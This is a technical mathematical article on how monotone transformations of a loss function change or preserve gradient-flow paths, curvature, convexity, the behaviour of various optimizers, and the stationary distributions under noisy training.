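*Continuous-Time Dynamics of the Difference-of-Convex Algorithm* (2026) derives the same identity for flows whose measure of distance varies from point to point, but the speed has to be measured in the flow's own distance. For example, the two losses that shared a flow earlier were (x² + 4y²)/2 with ordinary distance and (x² + y²)/2 with y steps counted at half length. Starting from (1, 1), the squared speed of their common run, added up over time, is 2.5 in ordinary distance and 1 in the other, which are the starting values of the two losses.

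Timed paths from every starting point give the gradient everywhere, and so determine L up to one additive constant for the whole connected space. In the two-valley example, timed paths would distinguish the transformed loss M from L, because near the bottom of the right valley, gradient flow on M moves up to 37 times as fast as gradient flow on L.

### Steepness without direction

An observer might instead know how steep the loss is at every point but not which direction is downhill. For a model with a billion parameters, the steepness is one number per point, while the full gradient is a billion numbers. For convex losses, the steepness is still enough.

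Daniilidis, Miclo and Salas (2022), in *Descent modulus and applications*, outline a short proof for convex, continuously differentiable losses that attain their minima. If L and M are equally steep everywhere, then

(∇L + ∇M) · (∇L − ∇M) = |∇L|² − |∇M|² = 0

Gradient flow on the sum L + M moves along −(∇L + ∇M), and by the equation above, L − M does not change in that direction. Because the sum is convex, every such path leads to a minimum, and the minima of the sum are the points where L and M are both at their lowest. At these points, L − M equals the difference between the two minimum values. Since L − M is constant along each path, it has this same value at every starting point, so L and M differ by a constant.

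The argument fails for losses that are not convex, because the flow on the sum can stop where ∇L and ∇M are nonzero and opposite. *Determination of functions by metric slopes* (Daniilidis and Salas, 2021) gives a one-parameter example. The loss L equals sin x between −π/2 and π/2, (x + π/2)² − 1 to the left of that interval, and (x − π/2)² + 1 to the right. Its mirror image, M(x) = L(−x), is as steep as L at every x. But from x = 0, gradient flow on L moves left towards −π/2, and gradient flow on M moves right towards π/2. L + M is zero between those two points, so gradient flow on the sum stays at x = 0.

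The two losses have the same critical points, −π/2 and π/2, but L is −1 at the first and 1 at the second, while M has these values reversed. Daniilidis and Salas prove that if two continuous losses with compact sublevel sets have the same finite steepness everywhere and differ by the same constant at every critical point, then they differ by that constant everywhere. In ordinary finite-dimensional space, compact sublevel sets mean that the settings below any given loss stay within a bounded region. This condition excludes pairs like arctan x and −arctan x, which are equally steep but have no critical points at which to compare them.

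Their proof uses a chain of separate steps instead of the flow. They multiply L by a number slightly greater than 1, which makes it steeper than M wherever the slope is not zero. From any such point, some step lowers the enlarged L by more than it lowers M, so the enlarged L minus M decreases. Repeating such steps eventually leads to a critical point, where this difference is known, so it must have been larger at the start. Letting the multiplier shrink to 1 gives an upper bound on M − L, and swapping L and M gives the lower bound.

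For the two-valley landscape, then, the steepness at every point and the three critical values, 0, 1 and 2, would be enough to reconstruct the loss.

### How a transformation changes curvature

The paths do not determine f, so a property of the loss that changes with f is not a property of the paths. Many of the properties that researchers study concern curvature, which is described by the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope with respect to the i-th parameter changes as the j-th parameter increases.

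The i-th slope of f(L) is f′(L) ∂L/∂θᵢ. Differentiating this product with respect to θⱼ gives

f′(L) ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ + f″(L) (∂L/∂θᵢ)(∂L/∂θⱼ)

or, writing g for the gradient of L,

Hessian of f(L) = f′(L) H + f″(L) ggᵀ

*Loss-Transformation Invariance in the Damped Newton Method* (Shestakov, Bohara and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to find which losses a transformation can make convex. The matrix ggᵀ contributes curvature only in directions with a component along the gradient, so along a level set the transformation just multiplies the curvature by f′.

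The valley L = (x² + 4y²)/2 shows the difference. At (1, 1), the gradient is (1, 4), and the direction (4, −1) is tangent to the level set.

| Loss | Curvature along the gradient | Curvature along the level set |
|---|---|---|
| L | 3.82 | 1.18 |
| e^L | 253.7 | 14.3 |
| ln L | −1.19 | 0.47 |

The other two losses have 12.2 and 0.4 times the first loss's curvature along the level set, and their gradient lengths differ by the same factors. Dividing this curvature by the gradient's length therefore gives the same result for all three losses, and this ratio measures how sharply the level set bends. But even the sign of the curvature along the gradient depends on the transformation.

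At a critical point g is zero, so the transformation multiplies the whole Hessian by f′(L). Minima remain minima, and saddles remain saddles with the same number of downhill directions. The ratios between curvatures also stay the same. At the bottom of this valley the curvatures are 1 and 4 for L and 2 and 8 for e^(2L). The ratio is 4 for both, so the path from (1, 1) follows y = x⁴. Each minimum also keeps its basin, the set of starting points whose paths end there, because the paths are the same.

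The curvatures themselves change, and so does the sharpness of a minimum, which researchers often measure by its largest curvature. Multiplying the loss by 10 makes every minimum ten times as sharp. A transformation can also change the relative sharpness of two minima. If they have the same sharpness but losses of 0 and 1, replacing L by e^L makes the second 2.7 times as sharp as the first. In the two-valley example, replacing L by M multiplies the sharpness of the right-hand minimum by 37 and leaves the left-hand one unchanged.

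Theorems about optimization often assume a smoothness constant, a number K such that the gradient changes by at most K times the distance moved. The functions x², √(1 + x²) and e^(x²) are all increasing functions of x², but their smoothness constants differ. The smallest K is 2 for x² and 1 for √(1 + x²), and no K works for e^(x²) because its curvature grows without limit.

### When a transformation can make a loss convex

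Convexity is the most important property that a transformation can destroy. For example, the loss x² is convex, but applying ln(1 + L) to it gives ln(1 + x²), whose second derivative is negative when |x| > 1. An increasing transformation does preserve quasiconvexity, because the sets of settings below each level stay the same and only the values of the levels change.

An increasing transformation can also make a non-convex loss convex. For e^(cL) with c > 0, the Hessian is a positive multiple of H + c ggᵀ, so increasing c adds upward curvature along the gradient. If L = ln(1 + x²), the transformed loss is convex for any c of at least 1/2. It is √(1 + x²) when c = 1/2 and 1 + x² when c = 1. An increasing transformation with positive slope can't change the sign of the curvature in directions tangent to a level set, so it can't make a loss convex if the loss curves downwards in one of those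 directions.

In 1949, Bruno de Finetti asked which families of nested convex sets can be the level sets of a convex function. Connell and Rasmusen (2017), in *Concavifying the Quasiconcave*, return to Werner Fenchel's 1953 version of the question, which has a long history in utility theory. Economists usually maximise, so they ask which quasiconcave functions an increasing transformation can make concave. For losses, the question is which quasiconvex ones have a convex version with the same paths. These losses form a class between the convex and the quasiconvex ones, which *Structure-Preserving Neural Approximation of Convex, Semiconvex, and Quasiconvex Functions* (2026) calls convex transformable.

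Some quasiconvex losses have no convex version. One obstacle is a flat point that is not a minimum, because transformations with positive slope keep critical points, and every critical point of a convex loss is a global minimum. Shestakov and colleagues give the example |1 + (x − 1)⁵|, which has its minimum at x = 0 and a flat point at x = 1.

A less obvious obstacle can arise without any critical points. Hosoya discusses an example by Arrow and Enthoven, defined where both parameters are positive:

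L = x − 1 + √((x + 1)² + 4y)

Its level sets are straight. The level L = 2 is the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 2), and L = 4 is the segment from (2, 0) to (0, 6). The segments spread apart towards the y-axis, so the loss is less steep there. Along the level L = 2, the gradient is 1.5 times as long near (1, 0) as near (0, 2).

Suppose f(L) were convex for some f with positive slope. A convex loss never falls below any of its tangent planes. Since f(L) is constant along the segment, its tangent plane at one point of the segment would touch it along the whole segment, and f(L) would have the same gradient at each of those points. But its gradient there is f′(2) times the gradient of L, which changes along the segment, so no such f exists. Hosoya's own proof, which uses an idea of Fenchel's, also rules out convex versions that are not differentiable.

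*A note on quasi-convex functions* (2017) gives an example with three parameters that no smooth, strictly monotone transformation can make convex, even within a small ball. Connell and Rasmusen's result, restated for losses, is that a strictly increasing transformation can make a loss strictly convex if and only if the loss meets an explicit regularity condition and is strictly quasiconvex, except possibly for a flat stretch at its minimum. The Arrow–Enthoven loss is not strictly quasiconvex because its level sets contain straight segments.

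The table compares a single f with transformations that can differ from valley to valley. Every transformation has a positive slope throughout, and in the last column each valley has only one minimum.

| Property of the loss | One f for the whole landscape | A different f in each valley |
|---|---|---|
| Paths, endpoints and basins | Kept | Kept |
| Critical points and their types | Kept | Kept |
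| Ratios of curvatures at one critical point | Kept | Kept |
| Connected pieces of level sets | Kept | Kept |
| Which of two settings in the same valley is better | Kept | Kept |
| Which of two settings in different valleys is better | Kept | Can change |
| Which minimum is global | Kept | Can change |
| Quasiconvexity | Kept | Not applicable, since a quasiconvex loss has no separate valleys |
| Convexity | Can change | Not applicable, for the same reason |
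| Ratios of loss differences | Can change | Can change |
| Length of the gradient | Can change | Can change |
| Sharpness of a minimum | Can change | Can change |
| Smoothness constant | Can change | Can change |

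## Which transformations practical optimizers ignore

On a computer, training takes separate steps, and a step can be too long. Suppose that every step still uses the whole dataset, so that the gradient contains no noise. By the chain rule, a gradient-descent step on f(L) with learning rate η leads to

θ − η f′(L(θ)) ∇L(θ)

A gradient descent step on f(L) with learning rate η is a step on L with learning rate η f′(L), so transforming the loss makes the effective learning rate depend on the loss. Dividing the learning rate by f′(L) at every step undoes this change, so training on f(L) visits exactly the same points as training on L, whatever the step size.

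A new language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives every token roughly the same probability, so its loss is about ln 50,000, or 10.8 nats. The multiplier for perplexity equals the perplexity itself, so it starts at about 50,000 and falls to 20 when the loss is 3 and 7.4 when the loss is 2. Training on perplexity at a fixed learning rate is therefore the same as training on cross-entropy with a learning rate that starts 50,000 times as high and falls by a factor of about 6,800 by the time the loss reaches 2. In gradient flow, this would change only how fast the parameters move along the same path.

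### When steps leave the path

Gradient descent on L = (x² + 4y²)/2 from (1, 1) with η = 0.1 first steps to (0.9, 0.6) and then continues towards the minimum. Replacing L with e^L multiplies the gradient by e^L, which is 12.2 at the start, so the same learning rate acts like 1.22. The first step lands at (−0.22, −3.87), where L has risen from 2.5 to 30. The multiplier there is about 10¹³, and the second step moves the parameters more than 10¹³ units away.

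*Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) gives the standard explanation. Along a direction with curvature λ, each step multiplies a small displacement by 1 − ηλ, so the displacement shrinks only if ηλ is below 2. The largest curvature in the valley is 4, so training on L requires η below 0.5. Training on e^L requires η e^L to stay below 0.5, which at the start means η below 0.041. Near the minimum, where e^L is close to 1, that rate is about one twelfth of the limit.

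In neural networks, the curvature changes during training. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, trained an image classifier on full batches with η = 0.01. Its sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss, rose until it reached the limit of 2/η = 200 at around step 2,900. The parameters then began to oscillate along the most curved direction, and the loss went up. These oscillations pushed the parameters towards regions of lower curvature, which kept the run from diverging. The sharpness fell below 200, the oscillations shrank, and the cycle began again. For the rest of training, the sharpness stayed near 200 while the loss fell unevenly, a regime researchers call the edge of stability.

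*Rod Flow* (2026) reports that gradient flow approximates gradient descent accurately until the sharpness reaches the limit. At the edge the approximation is no longer accurate, and Cohen and colleagues find that the two take different routes through parameter space. Transforming the loss changes where this happens. The limit on the curvature of L when training on f(L) is roughly 2/(η f′(L)). For perplexity, e^L, with a fixed η, this limit is 6,800 times higher at a loss of 2 than at the start. Runs on L and on e^L can therefore reach the edge, and leave the gradient-flow path, at different points.

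Large language models show similar behaviour. The Hessian takes too much compute to calculate at that scale, so in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) take the direction of the next update and search for the smallest learning rate, η_c, at which a step in that direction would raise the loss. The search takes five or six evaluations of the model. They call 2/η_c the critical sharpness. In saved checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, they find that critical sharpness keeps rising during training, as it does in small networks.

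An increasing transformation f preserves the order of loss values, so the shortest step along a given direction that raises the loss ends at the same point for L and f(L). When the update is the gradient itself, f multiplies it by f′(L), which divides η_c by f′(L) and multiplies the critical sharpness by exactly f′(L).

A transformation can also make every fixed learning rate too large for convergence. For the one-parameter loss L = x²/2, √L is equally steep everywhere except at the minimum, so with η = 0.1 each gradient descent step has length 0.071. Starting at x = 1, the parameter reaches 0.010 after 14 steps, moves to −0.061, and then alternates between these two values forever.

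Arora, Li and Panigrahi (2022), in *Understanding Gradient Descent on Edge of Stability in Deep Learning*, show that with many parameters, replacing a loss L with √L can change which minimum gradient descent finds. For example, the loss L = (1 + x²)y² is zero everywhere on the line y = 0. Gradient flow on L or √L approaches that line and stops there. Gradient descent on √L follows gradient flow until it is close to the line, then jumps back and forth across it. Each jump also moves x slightly towards zero, where the minimum is least sharp. From the update rule with learning rate η, x shrinks by a factor of about 1 − η²/2 per step, so with η = 0.01 it takes about 20,000 steps to fall to 37 per cent of its value.

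Arora and colleagues prove that this drift towards flatter minima occurs for a broad class of losses when the learning rate is small. They occasionally add a tiny random disturbance for the proof, but the drift appears without it in their experiments. Gradient descent on L itself, with a small enough learning rate, converges without this drift. The choice between L and √L therefore affects the final model, even though the two losses have the same gradient-flow paths.

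### What first-order methods ignore

An optimizer ignores a transformation of the loss L if, from the same start and with the same settings, it visits the same points on the transformed loss as on L. *The affine scale invariance of minimization algorithms* (Lyness, 1979) develops a general theory of this kind. It compares a function f(x) with h + m f(Ax + d), where h and m change the zero and unit of the function values, and A and d change the parameter coordinates. The two problems are mathematically equivalent, but an algorithm may carry out apparently unrelated calculations on them. Lyness therefore defines invariance relative to a stated group of transformations, so an algorithm can be invariant to one group and not to another.

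Adding a constant to the loss is the only transformation that leaves the steps of plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate unchanged. Doubling the loss doubles every step, but halving the learning rate cancels this for the whole run.

Normalised gradient descent divides the gradient by its length, so every step has length η. The factor f′(L) cancels, so any transformation with positive slope leaves the steps unchanged. The method still does not follow the gradient-flow path. With a fixed learning rate, its steps never shrink, so it cannot settle at a minimum. Arora and colleagues prove that on a quadratic loss it eventually oscillates along the direction of greatest curvature.

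In *Why β₁ = β₂ Is Dynamically Special in Adam*, Fernández-Hernández, Pérez-Corral and colleagues (2026) compare optimizers by how much of the gradient's size they discard. SignSGD keeps only the sign of each entry. Muon, which treats the gradient of a weight matrix as a matrix, approximately keeps its singular directions and discards its singular values. When applied only to the current gradient, both operations remove a common positive factor, so they also ignore f. But they lead to different paths from gradient flow. In the valley, gradient flow from (1, 1) follows y = x⁴, while signSGD moves straight along the diagonal y = x for every f with positive slope.

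Exact line search moves in the direction of steepest descent to the lowest point on that line. An increasing transformation does not move the lowest point, so the method again takes the same steps on f(L) as on L for every f with positive slope. From (1, 1) in the valley, it goes to (0.74, −0.05) on both L and e^L.

Practical line searches usually accept a step if it lowers the loss by at least some fraction of what the initial slope predicts. For the step to (0.74, −0.05), L falls by half its predicted amount, and e^L falls by only a fifth of its own. With a threshold of 30 per cent, the search accepts the step on L and rejects it on e^L. Multiplying the loss by a constant or adding a constant to it does not change these fractions.

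Momentum replaces the current gradient with a weighted sum of current and past gradients, with weights that shrink by a factor of β per step. Multiplying the loss by a constant still has the same effect as changing the learning rate. But a general f scales each gradient by a multiplier that depends on the loss when that gradient was computed, so no single learning rate can correct for all of them. For example, if cross-entropy falls by 1 nat over ten steps, the gradient from ten steps ago counts 2.7 times as much relative to the current one when training on perplexity as it does when training on cross-entropy.

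The discrepancy disappears as the step size shrinks, because the loss then barely changes over the steps whose gradients still count in the sum. Singh extends the change-of-clock result to momentum in this limit. An experiment in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (Lee and Lee, 2026) supports the approximation. Lee and Lee trained image classifiers from the same starting point with ten optimizers, nine of which use memory, in batches of 4,096 images. With β = 0.9, the past gradients add up to about ten times the current one, so momentum moves about ten times as fast as plain gradient descent. Once Lee and Lee adjusted for such factors, the curves of loss and sharpness almost coincided at low learning rates. At high rates they separated, as each optimizer reached its own stability limit.

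### Adam's two memories

Adam, a default optimizer for many kinds of networks, keeps two running averages for each parameter, m of the gradient and v of the squared gradient. Its step is η m/(√v + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) explains that multiplying the loss by c multiplies m by c and v by c², so m/√v stays the same. *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?* (2026) notes that the step is exactly invariant only when ε is zero.

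The exception matters when gradients are very small. With ε = 10⁻⁸ and a steady gradient of 10⁻⁶, ε shortens the step by 1 per cent. Dividing the loss by 1,000 reduces the gradient to 10⁻⁹, and ε then shortens the step by 91 per cent. Dividing ε by 1,000 as well would restore the original step.

Adam does not ignore factors that change over time, because m and v have memories of different lengths. With the standard settings, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the memories last about 10 and 1,000 steps. While a parameter's gradient keeps its sign and changes slowly, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues show that the normalised update m/√v is approximately

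sign(g) × (1 + (τ₂ − τ₁)δ)

where τ₁ and τ₂ are the memory lengths and δ is the relative change in the gradient's size per step. A shrinking gradient leaves v too large for the present, which makes the update smaller.

Training on f(L) adds the rate of change of ln f′(L) to δ. For perplexity, ln f′(L) is L, so the added term is the change in the loss per step. If the loss falls by 0.0001 nats per step, multiplying this term by the 990-step difference between Adam's two memories gives about −0.1, so Adam's updates are about a tenth smaller on perplexity than on cross-entropy. With β₂ = 0.95, which some language models use, the memories differ by only about ten steps and the effect is 0.1 per cent. Adam therefore removes most of the transformation's effect, whereas plain gradient descent at a loss of 3 would take steps 20 times as long on perplexity.

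Fernández-Hernández and colleagues found that Adam can respond strongly to changes in gradient size when training a small network to classify handwritten digits. They examined stretches where a gradient entry kept its sign for 1,000 steps. At the standard settings, they attributed 45 per cent of the update to the mismatch between the memories of Adam's two moving averages, and 42 per cent to the sign. With both β values at 0.9, the mismatch term vanished and the sign accounted for 98 per cent. These shares reflect changes in gradient size from any cause during ordinary training.

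Even with tiny steps, Adam does not follow the gradient-flow path, because it rescales each parameter separately. Singh tested this by fitting matrix models to four hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths per pixel. As the learning rate fell, Adam's solutions moved closer to those of gradient descent, but the gap eventually stopped shrinking. The remaining gap was hundreds to thousands of times the distance between two gradient-descent runs with different learning rates.

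### Newton's method

Newton's method uses curvature as well as slope. Its step is −αH⁻¹g, where g is the gradient, H the Hessian and α the step length, usually 1. On a quadratic loss with a minimum, a single step with α = 1 reaches the minimum.

For f(L), the gradient is f′g and the Hessian, from the formula in the previous section, is f′(H + r ggᵀ) with r = f″/f′. The factors f′ cancel, so the new step is −α(H + r ggᵀ)⁻¹g. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse of a matrix to which a multiple of ggᵀ has been added:

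(H + r ggᵀ)⁻¹ = H⁻¹ − r H⁻¹ggᵀH⁻¹ / (1 + r gᵀH⁻¹g)

Write q for the number gᵀH⁻¹g. Multiplying both sides by g gives

(H + r ggᵀ)⁻¹g = H⁻¹g − H⁻¹g × rq/(1 + rq) = H⁻¹g / (1 + rq)

The step on f(L) is therefore the step on L divided by 1 + rq. The formula applies if H is invertible and 1 + rq is not zero. If 1 + rq is negative, the two steps point in opposite directions.

At (1, 1) in the valley, q is 5. The full Newton step then gives very different results for five versions of the loss.

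| Loss | 1 + rq | Where the full step from (1, 1) lands |
|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | (0, 0), the minimum |
| L² | 3 | (0.67, 0.67) |
| e^L | 6 | (0.83, 0.83) |
| √L | 0 | Undefined, because the Hessian is not invertible |
| ln L | −1 | (2, 2), twice as far from the minimum |

Multiplying α by 1 + rq makes the run on f(L) pass through the same points as the run on L, even where 1 + rq is negative. Shestakov and colleagues prove this and use it to minimise a difficult loss with step lengths that correspond to an easier transformation of it. For example, the ordinary Newton method diverges on ln(1 + x²) when started at x = 0.8, but it converges with the step lengths that correspond to the convex loss 2x arctan x.

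The same result explains an earlier experimental finding about solving a set of linear inequalities by minimising the sum of the violations, each raised to the power p. The best fixed Newton step lengths for p = 2, 3, 4 and 5 were about 0.95, 1.95, 2.95 and 3.95. Shestakov and colleagues point out that the loss with power p is roughly the quadratic loss raised to the power p/2. For an exact quadratic, the correction factor 1 + rq is then p − 1, which is close to the observed values.

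Many practical versions add a multiple of the identity matrix, λI, to the Hessian to stabilize the steps. This Levenberg–Marquardt regularization breaks the invariance. Multiplying λ by f′ restores the step's direction but not its length, and the method has no separate step length that could correct this. Shestakov and colleagues prove that no rule for choosing λ restores the invariance in general.

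### Methods built for invariance

Conjugate gradient methods minimise a quadratic function of n parameters in at most n steps if every line search is exact. Each new search direction combines the current downhill direction with the previous search direction. On a transformed quadratic F(q(x)), these two directions are computed at different loss levels and scaled by different multipliers, so combining them gives the wrong search direction.

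Several researchers set out to repair this in the 1970s. As Al-Assady and Hassan (2006), in *A Hyperbolic Rational Model for Unconstrained Non-Linear Optimization*, recount, Fried treated a special case in 1971, and Boland and Kowalik another in 1979. The repair multiplies the weight of the previous direction by a ratio of slopes. In the Fletcher–Reeves version, the direction at step i becomes

dᵢ = −gᵢ + (F′ᵢ₋₁/F′ᵢ)(|gᵢ|²/|gᵢ₋₁|²) dᵢ₋₁

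With exact line searches, the method then visits the same points on F(q) as the ordinary method does on q. But the algorithm has access only to F(q), so it must assume a form for F and estimate the slopes from the observed values. Other papers try different forms; *A Logarithmic Conjugate Gradient Method Invariant to Nonlinear Scaling* (Moghrabi, 2004), for example, uses a logarithmic model.

Al-Assady and Hassan's method, which uses a model based on the hyperbolic sine, took 1,015 iterations in total on one set of 20 test problems, compared with 1,246 for the standard method. On another set, it took 774 iterations, compared with 1,046. The exact theory does not cover test functions such as Rosenbrock's curved valley, whose level sets are not ellipses. General convergence proofs came late. *On the convergence of conjugate gradient methods invariant to nonlinear scaling* (1996) proved two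 convergence theorems and reported that convergence had been an open question even for exact line searches.

Variable-metric methods estimate curvature from successive gradients. *Self-Scaling Variable Metric (SSVM) Algorithms* introduced a class of these methods that is invariant to rescaling the loss or the parameters. Spedicato (1976), in *A variable-metric method for function minimization derived from invariancy to nonlinear scaling*, started from invariance to nonlinear transformations. *A First-Order Variable Metric Method Invariant to Strictly Increasing Function Value Transformations* combines gradients with elements of evolution strategies, which search by ranking candidate solutions.

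A method that only ranks candidates by their loss is unaffected by an increasing transformation, because the transformation cannot change which candidate is better. Ollivier, Arnold and colleagues (2011), in *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms*, made this invariance a design principle, arguing that an invariant method's performance on one function extends to a whole class of functions. Their framework treats a function f, its cube and its signed cube root alike. The cube has zero slope where f is zero, so rank-based methods do not need the positive-slope condition. Replacing L with (L − 1)³ stops gradient flow at L = 1 but does not affect these methods.

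Information-geometric optimization keeps a probability distribution over parameter settings and gradually shifts it towards better ones. Akimoto and Ollivier (2013), in *Objective Improvement in Information-Geometric Optimization*, describe how it replaces the loss with quantiles:

1. For each setting x, find the probability that a random draw from the current distribution has a lower loss than x. This is the quantile of x.
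2. Convert the quantile into a weight that never increases as the quantile grows. A common choice gives equal positive weight to the best fraction of draws and zero to the rest. Tied settings share their weights equally.
3. Change the distribution so as to increase the average weight, keeping the weights fixed during the step. The method uses the natural gradient, which measures distance by how much the distribution changes and not by how much its parameters change.
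4. Compute new quantiles from the new distribution and repeat.

A computer estimates the quantiles by drawing a sample and ranking it by loss. For example, if the loss is L = x²/2 and x is drawn from a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1, four draws might be 1, 1.5, 2.5 and 4, with losses of 0.5, 1.125, 3.125 and 8. If the two draws with the lowest losses each get weight ½, their average x is 1.25, and an update with step size 0.5 moves the mean halfway there, to 1.625. The same kind of update reduces the variance to about 0.81. Replacing L with e^L changes the four losses to 1.6, 3.1, 22.8 and 2,981 but keeps their ranks, so the new mean and variance are the same.

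A method that used the raw values would behave differently, because the worst draw makes up 63 per cent of the total in L and 99 per cent in e^L. For Gaussian distributions, the ranked update matches the core of CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that adapts the mean and covariance of its search distribution.

The weights depend on the current distribution, so the method maximises a different function at each step. Akimoto and Ollivier prove that it still makes progress for a broad family of distributions, in a suitable parametrization and in the limit of very large samples. Under the rule that weights the best fraction q of draws equally, any step size up to 1 improves the q-quantile of the loss, which is the level that separates those draws from the rest. This limit on the step size does not depend on the loss, whereas in gradient descent it depends on the curvature.

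Using only rankings provides this robustness but discards the numerical values of the slopes and curvatures, which Newton's method uses to reach the minimum of a quadratic in one step. Full covariance adaptation is also impractical for large networks, since the covariance matrix of a billion parameters has about 5 × 10¹⁷ distinct entries.

In the table, a and b are constants with a > 0, and "any f" means any smooth transformation with positive slope. The entries for gradient-based methods apply away from critical points.

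| Method | Ignores with settings unchanged | Also ignores after an adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, fixed learning rate | L + b | Any f, if the learning rate is divided by f′(L) at each step |
| Normalised gradient descent | Any f | – |
| Gradient descent with exact line search | Any f | – |
| Gradient descent with momentum | L + b | aL + b, if the learning rate is divided by a; any f in the small-step limit, apart from speed |
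| Adam with ε = 0 | aL + b | Any f approximately, if f′(L) changes little over the longer memory |
| Adam with ε > 0 | L + b | aL + b, if ε is multiplied by a |
| Newton's method, fixed step length | aL + b | Any f, if the step length is multiplied by 1 + rq and this is not zero |
| Extended conjugate gradients, exact line search | Transformations of a quadratic that fit the assumed form | – |
| Information-geometric optimization and CMA-ES | Every strictly increasing transformation, even with zero slope or jumps | – |

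## Noise makes the size of loss differences matter

Gradient flow never increases the loss, but noise sometimes does. Small increases are common and large ones are rare, so the size of a loss difference matters as well as its sign.

The simplest model of this is Langevin dynamics, named after the physicist Paul Langevin, which adds random kicks of constant strength to gradient flow:

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(2T) dW

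Here dW stands for the kicks, which are independent from moment to moment and equally strong in every direction. Their strength depends on T, the temperature. A run of this kind never settles, but the share of time it spends near each setting approaches a fixed distribution, with density proportional to

e^(−L(θ)/T)

*Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) states this result, the Gibbs distribution, under standard regularity conditions, including that L grows fast enough far from the origin for the density to have a finite integral.

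The formula comes from balancing two flows across many runs with density p. The gradient carries the runs downhill at a rate p∇L, and the kicks spread them from crowded regions to emptier ones at a rate T∇p. The flows cancel when T∇p = −p∇L, so ln p falls by 1/T for each unit increase in L.

*Rethinking the Diffusion Model from a Langevin Perspective* (2026) derives the exponential in another way. The kicks favour no position, so the density at a setting can depend only on its loss. For two independent systems, the joint density is the product of their densities, and the joint loss is the sum of their losses. An exponential fits because it turns sums into products.

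### Two valleys at one temperature

Suppose a landscape has two equally wide, flat-bottomed valleys, one at L = 1 and one at L = 2. At T = 1, a long run spends e^(−1)/e^(−2) ≈ 2.7 times as long in the lower valley as in the upper one. The table repeats the calculation for other versions of the loss with the same gradient-flow paths.

| Loss | Lower valley | Upper valley | Odds at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
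| L | 1 | 2 | 2.7 to 1 |
| L + 7 | 8 | 9 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2L | 2 | 4 | 7.4 to 1 |
| L² | 1 | 4 | 20 to 1 |
| e^L | 2.7 | 7.4 | 107 to 1 |
| ln L | 0 | 0.69 | 2 to 1 |

Adding a constant to the loss L still has no effect, because it multiplies the density by the same number everywhere. Multiplying L by a constant changes the odds in the same way as dividing the temperature T by that constant. Doubling both L and T therefore leaves the odds unchanged, and the run behaves exactly as before but at twice the speed.

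No change of temperature can undo a curved transformation. At T = 3, L² gives these two valleys their original odds of 2.7 to 1. But with a third valley of the same width at L = 3, the odds between the second and third are 2.7 to 1 under L and 5.3 to 1 under L² at T = 3. Two losses at two temperatures have the same long-run distribution only if L/T and f(L)/T′ differ by a constant, so f has to be affine. Noise therefore makes the loss cardinal, meaning that the relative sizes of loss differences matter as well as the order of the losses, just as lotteries make utility cardinal.

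If the valleys have curved bottoms, squaring the loss also multiplies the curvature at each minimum by 2L, a factor of 2 in the lower valley and 4 in the upper one. This makes the upper valley narrower relative to the lower one, so the run spends even less time there.

Noise also lets training move between valleys that gradient flow keeps apart. In the earlier landscape, whose minima have losses of 0 and 1, the altered loss M lowered the right-hand minimum from 1 to −5 without changing any gradient-flow path. With noise at T = 1, the density under L is 2.7 times higher at the left-hand minimum than at the right-hand one, while under M it is 148 times higher at the right-hand minimum.

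A run may need a very long time to reach this distribution because it has to cross the barriers between valleys. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021) recall in *Power-law escape rate of SGD* that the rate of escape from a valley is proportional to e^(−ΔL/T), where ΔL is the height of the barrier. At T = 1, raising a barrier from 1 to 20 slows the escape by a factor of about 180 million. Barrier height therefore matters even in runs far too short to reach the distribution.

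### Why batch noise is different

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is gradient descent with random batches. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) notes that SGD differs from Langevin dynamics in that it takes discrete steps and its noise varies with position and direction. Langevin dynamics is the small-step limit of other algorithms, which add artificial Gaussian noise to each update.

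*Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) also objects that batch noise can be heavy-tailed, meaning that very large kicks are much more common than under a Gaussian distribution, and that the Langevin picture assumes training reaches a steady state. In their review of the field, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) point out that SGD need not have a Gibbs distribution.

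For squared-error loss, Mori and colleagues work out what the noise looks like. If the model's error on an example is r, the per-example loss is r²/2, and its gradient is r times the gradient of the model's output. The square of that gradient is proportional to r², and so to the per-example loss. They then assume that an example's loss is uncorrelated with how sensitively its output responds to the parameters, an approximation they check in experiments. Near a minimum, the covariance of the noise is then roughly

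(2L/B) H

where B is the batch size and H the Hessian at the minimum. There is almost no noise in flat directions, and it weakens as the loss falls.

When the noise variance is proportional to the loss, the odds between two valleys depend on the ratio of their losses instead of the difference. *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics* (2025) gives a formula for the long-run distribution when the noise strength depends on position. If the variance is 2TL instead of 2T, the formula gives a density proportional to L^(−1−1/T). At T = 1, a valley at L = 1 is then favored 4 to 1 over one at L = 2. The odds are the same for valleys at L = 10 and L = 20, where constant noise would give 22,000 to 1.

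Mori and colleagues find a similar rule for escape from a valley by changing the clock. If time runs at a rate equal to the current loss, SGD on L becomes a noisy flow on ln L, and the strength of its noise no longer depends on the loss. For small learning rates, the escape rate is then proportional to

(L at the saddle / L at the minimum)^(−(B/(ηh) + 1 − n/2))

where h is the curvature at the minimum along the escape route and n is the number of strongly curved directions. Take B/(ηh) = 10 and n = 1, and compare a climb from 1 to 2 with a climb from 0.1 to 1.1. Both barriers have height 1, and constant noise would make them equally hard to cross. Under this formula, if the curvatures are the same, the second escape is about 60 million times slower.

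Adding a constant to the loss changes the ratios between its values but not the training. The noise remains proportional to the original squared error, which is zero for a perfect fit, so the ratios in the formula are ratios of squared errors.

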